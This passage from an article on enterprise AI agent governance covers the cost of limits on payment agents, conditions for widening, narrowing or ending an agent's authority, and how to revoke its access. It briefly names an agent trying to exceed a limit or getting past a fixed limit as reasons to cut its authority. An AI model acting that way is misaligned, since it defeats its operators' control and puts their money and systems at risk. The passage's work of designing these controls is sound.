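Interruptions slow work down. Among business customers that adopted Anthropic's automated check, those using it submitted about 25% more finished code changes, though the keenest users may already have been more productive. Limits also take work to define. An executive at Illumio, which sells containment products, told Zorz that companies put off restricting a useful new agent until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

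A company can estimate what a limit would cost before deciding whether to impose it. If the payment limits sent one invoice in ten back to the clerks, the company would lose about $30,000 of the agent's $300,000 in yearly savings. In the earlier example, the chance of a $5 million fraud had an expected cost of $100,000 a year. The limits would pay for themselves if they cut that cost by more than 30%, and the daily limit alone would remove nearly all of it.

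The objection is stronger for agents whose value depends on broad access, such as an assistant that searches all of an executive's email and acts on what it finds. Limiting that agent to one folder may remove most of its value. If the company can't make the possible loss acceptable another way, it should not deploy the agent.

### When to change an agent's authority

As with a pilot, the company should set the conditions for changing an agent's authority in advance.

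| Change | Conditions | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| Widen | Enough correct actions at the current level, checked independently; fixed limits stop every test attack; a recent recovery test succeeded | The business owner and the security leader together |
| Narrow | The agent tries to exceed a limit; reviewers miss a planted error; logs have gaps; the model, tools or type of work changes | The system automatically, or any employee responsible for the agent |
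| End | No one owns the agent; it gets past a fixed limit and the company can't fix the gap; recovery keeps failing; it costs more than it saves | The business owner or the security leader alone |

Security leaders may have little say in whether agents are deployed. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that chief information or technology officers approve 54.5% of agent deployments, while the security chief can approve them in only 15.8% of organisations. Where another executive approves deployments, the security leader needs at least the power to narrow or stop them.

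A long record of approvals is poor evidence for widening an agent's authority, because the clerks may have approved payments without reading them. The company needs a record of payments that someone has checked against the invoices, and it needs a longer record as the stakes rise. Suppose the agent may pay up to $2,000 at a time and has made 3,000 checked payments without an error. By the statistical rule of three, its true error rate is probably below one in 1,000. Over 20,000 payments a year, that could still mean 20 wrong payments and a loss of up to $40,000. If the limit were $10,000, the same error rate could mean a loss of up to $200,000. To keep the possible loss at $40,000, the company would need 15,000 checked payments without an error.

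The company should also relax one limit at a time. If it raises the payment limit and admits new suppliers in the same week, and errors then rise, it won't know which change caused them.

A company should reduce an agent's authority faster than it expands it, and without waiting for a meeting. Anthropic's coding tool, for example, goes back to asking the user for approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Microsoft is adding controls that grant an agent access for each task and restrict that access as the agent's risk rises (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring*). A company without such a product can set its payment system to return the agent to drafting payments after one attempt to pay an unapproved account. The agent should also return to drafting when its model changes, until the company has repeated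 its tests, because Gray Swan found large differences between models from the same developer.

Ending a deployment is harder if the agent shares an account. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey that Aembit paid for, 43% of organisations used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents use a person's identity. Blocking a shared account may also stop other software, and blocking an employee's account locks out the employee, so staff may hesitate in an emergency. If each agent has its own account, staff can block one agent without disrupting anything else. They should then cancel its scheduled tasks, hand unfinished work to a named person, keep the logs, and try the old credentials to confirm they no longer work.
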